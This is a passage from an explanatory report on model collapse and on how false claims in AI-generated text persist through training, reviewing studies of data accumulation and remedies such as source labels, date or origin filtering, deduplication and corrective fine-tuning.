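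Adding generated data to existing real data, rather than replacing it, does not always prevent model collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that this accumulation protects models that are mathematically well behaved, but that others can still collapse severely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in one simple setting if generated data fully replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible, although they also describe keeping enough real data as a way to prevent it.

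For large public models, the evidence favours Schaeffer and colleagues' forecast. They expect no catastrophic decline, partly because leading developers already hold human text from before AI content became widespread, but they expect models to lose some rare information. How much they will lose is unknown. An organization that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on reports written by its predecessor is at greater risk of catastrophic decline, especially if it discards the older human documents each time.

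Keeping the old data does not protect against particular false claims. False reports accumulate in the data just as true ones do, so a developer could avoid model collapse and still train a model that repeats those reports' errors.

### Which remedies have been tested

Researchers have tested some remedies by training models, but often for a different purpose from stopping false claims:

| Remedy | Evidence from training |
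|---|---|
| Labels that mark corrected text | Proposed; the successful test put labels in prompts |
| Labels that name a source | Tested for efficient learning, not for correcting errors |
| Further training on the correct facts | Tested, with mixed results |
| Filtering by origin or date | Keeping real data limits collapse; proposed for false claims |
| Removing duplicates | Indirect evidence from small models |
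| Leaving out unchecked reports | Indirect evidence from one experiment on false posts |

Gracia proposes that each document in a dataset carry a link to its correction or retraction notice, so that developers can drop, replace or flag it. The EU, the editors of Internet standards and the scholarly registry Crossref already publish the necessary information. It is less certain whether a model would learn to discount flagged text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) describes fine-tuning experiments in which models learned which random tags marked useful text, and then learned more from new text with those tags. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that junk data reduced the number of facts a model could store, and that marking reliable text with its website's name helped considerably.

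Source labels may help training for reasons that have little to do with reliability. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), adding web addresses to documents made training more efficient, but topic labels written by a model worked about as well. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also reports faster learning with web addresses. Neither result shows that a model would reject an error because it was labelled as coming from an unreliable source. A position paper, *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025), proposes including false claims in fine-tuning data, each labelled as false and paired with a correction.

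A model is hard to correct after it has learned an error. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model on text that left out the false capitals, its false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals corrected its direct answers, and it then preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time. But it won only 10.8% of the guessing games, slightly worse than chance, while a model that had never learned the false capitals won 88.4% after the same extra training.

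In that worst case, false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers instead added false statements beside the true ones, as on the web, the corrected model still won 82.7%. These tests are a reason to check decisions as well as direct answers, but they used only one model and three runs each, so they don't measure how often correction fails.

Filtering by date, which would mean keeping mainly text from before late 2022, would exclude most AI-written errors but also what people have learned since. It would not have kept out the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which came from old scans and human translations, or most of the quotation errors in medical articles. Filtering by origin depends on recognising AI text. Xie and Hu describe proposals to do this with watermarks, but much existing AI text has none. Detection software is not reliable enough to replace them in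 many languages. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested found only 15% of the AI text in their non-English benchmark.

Removing duplicates should help if frequency matters as much as it did in Krestnikov's experiments. But deduplication software can miss rephrased errors and delete corrections. The original and corrected texts of the EU directive on keeping records are almost identical, so a program that kept only one might keep the uncorrected text.

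An organization that fine-tunes its own model has the simpler option of leaving out every unchecked report. In the bushfire experiment, the false claim almost disappeared when neutral text replaced the false posts. Ordinary reports contain a much smaller share of errors, so the benefit would be smaller. The organization can still make unchecked reports available through search, with a visible warning. It should also keep the original model and a list of the documents used in fine-tuning. If someone later finds a serious error in one of them, staff can repeat the fine-tuning from the original model without that document, instead of trying to remove the error with more training.
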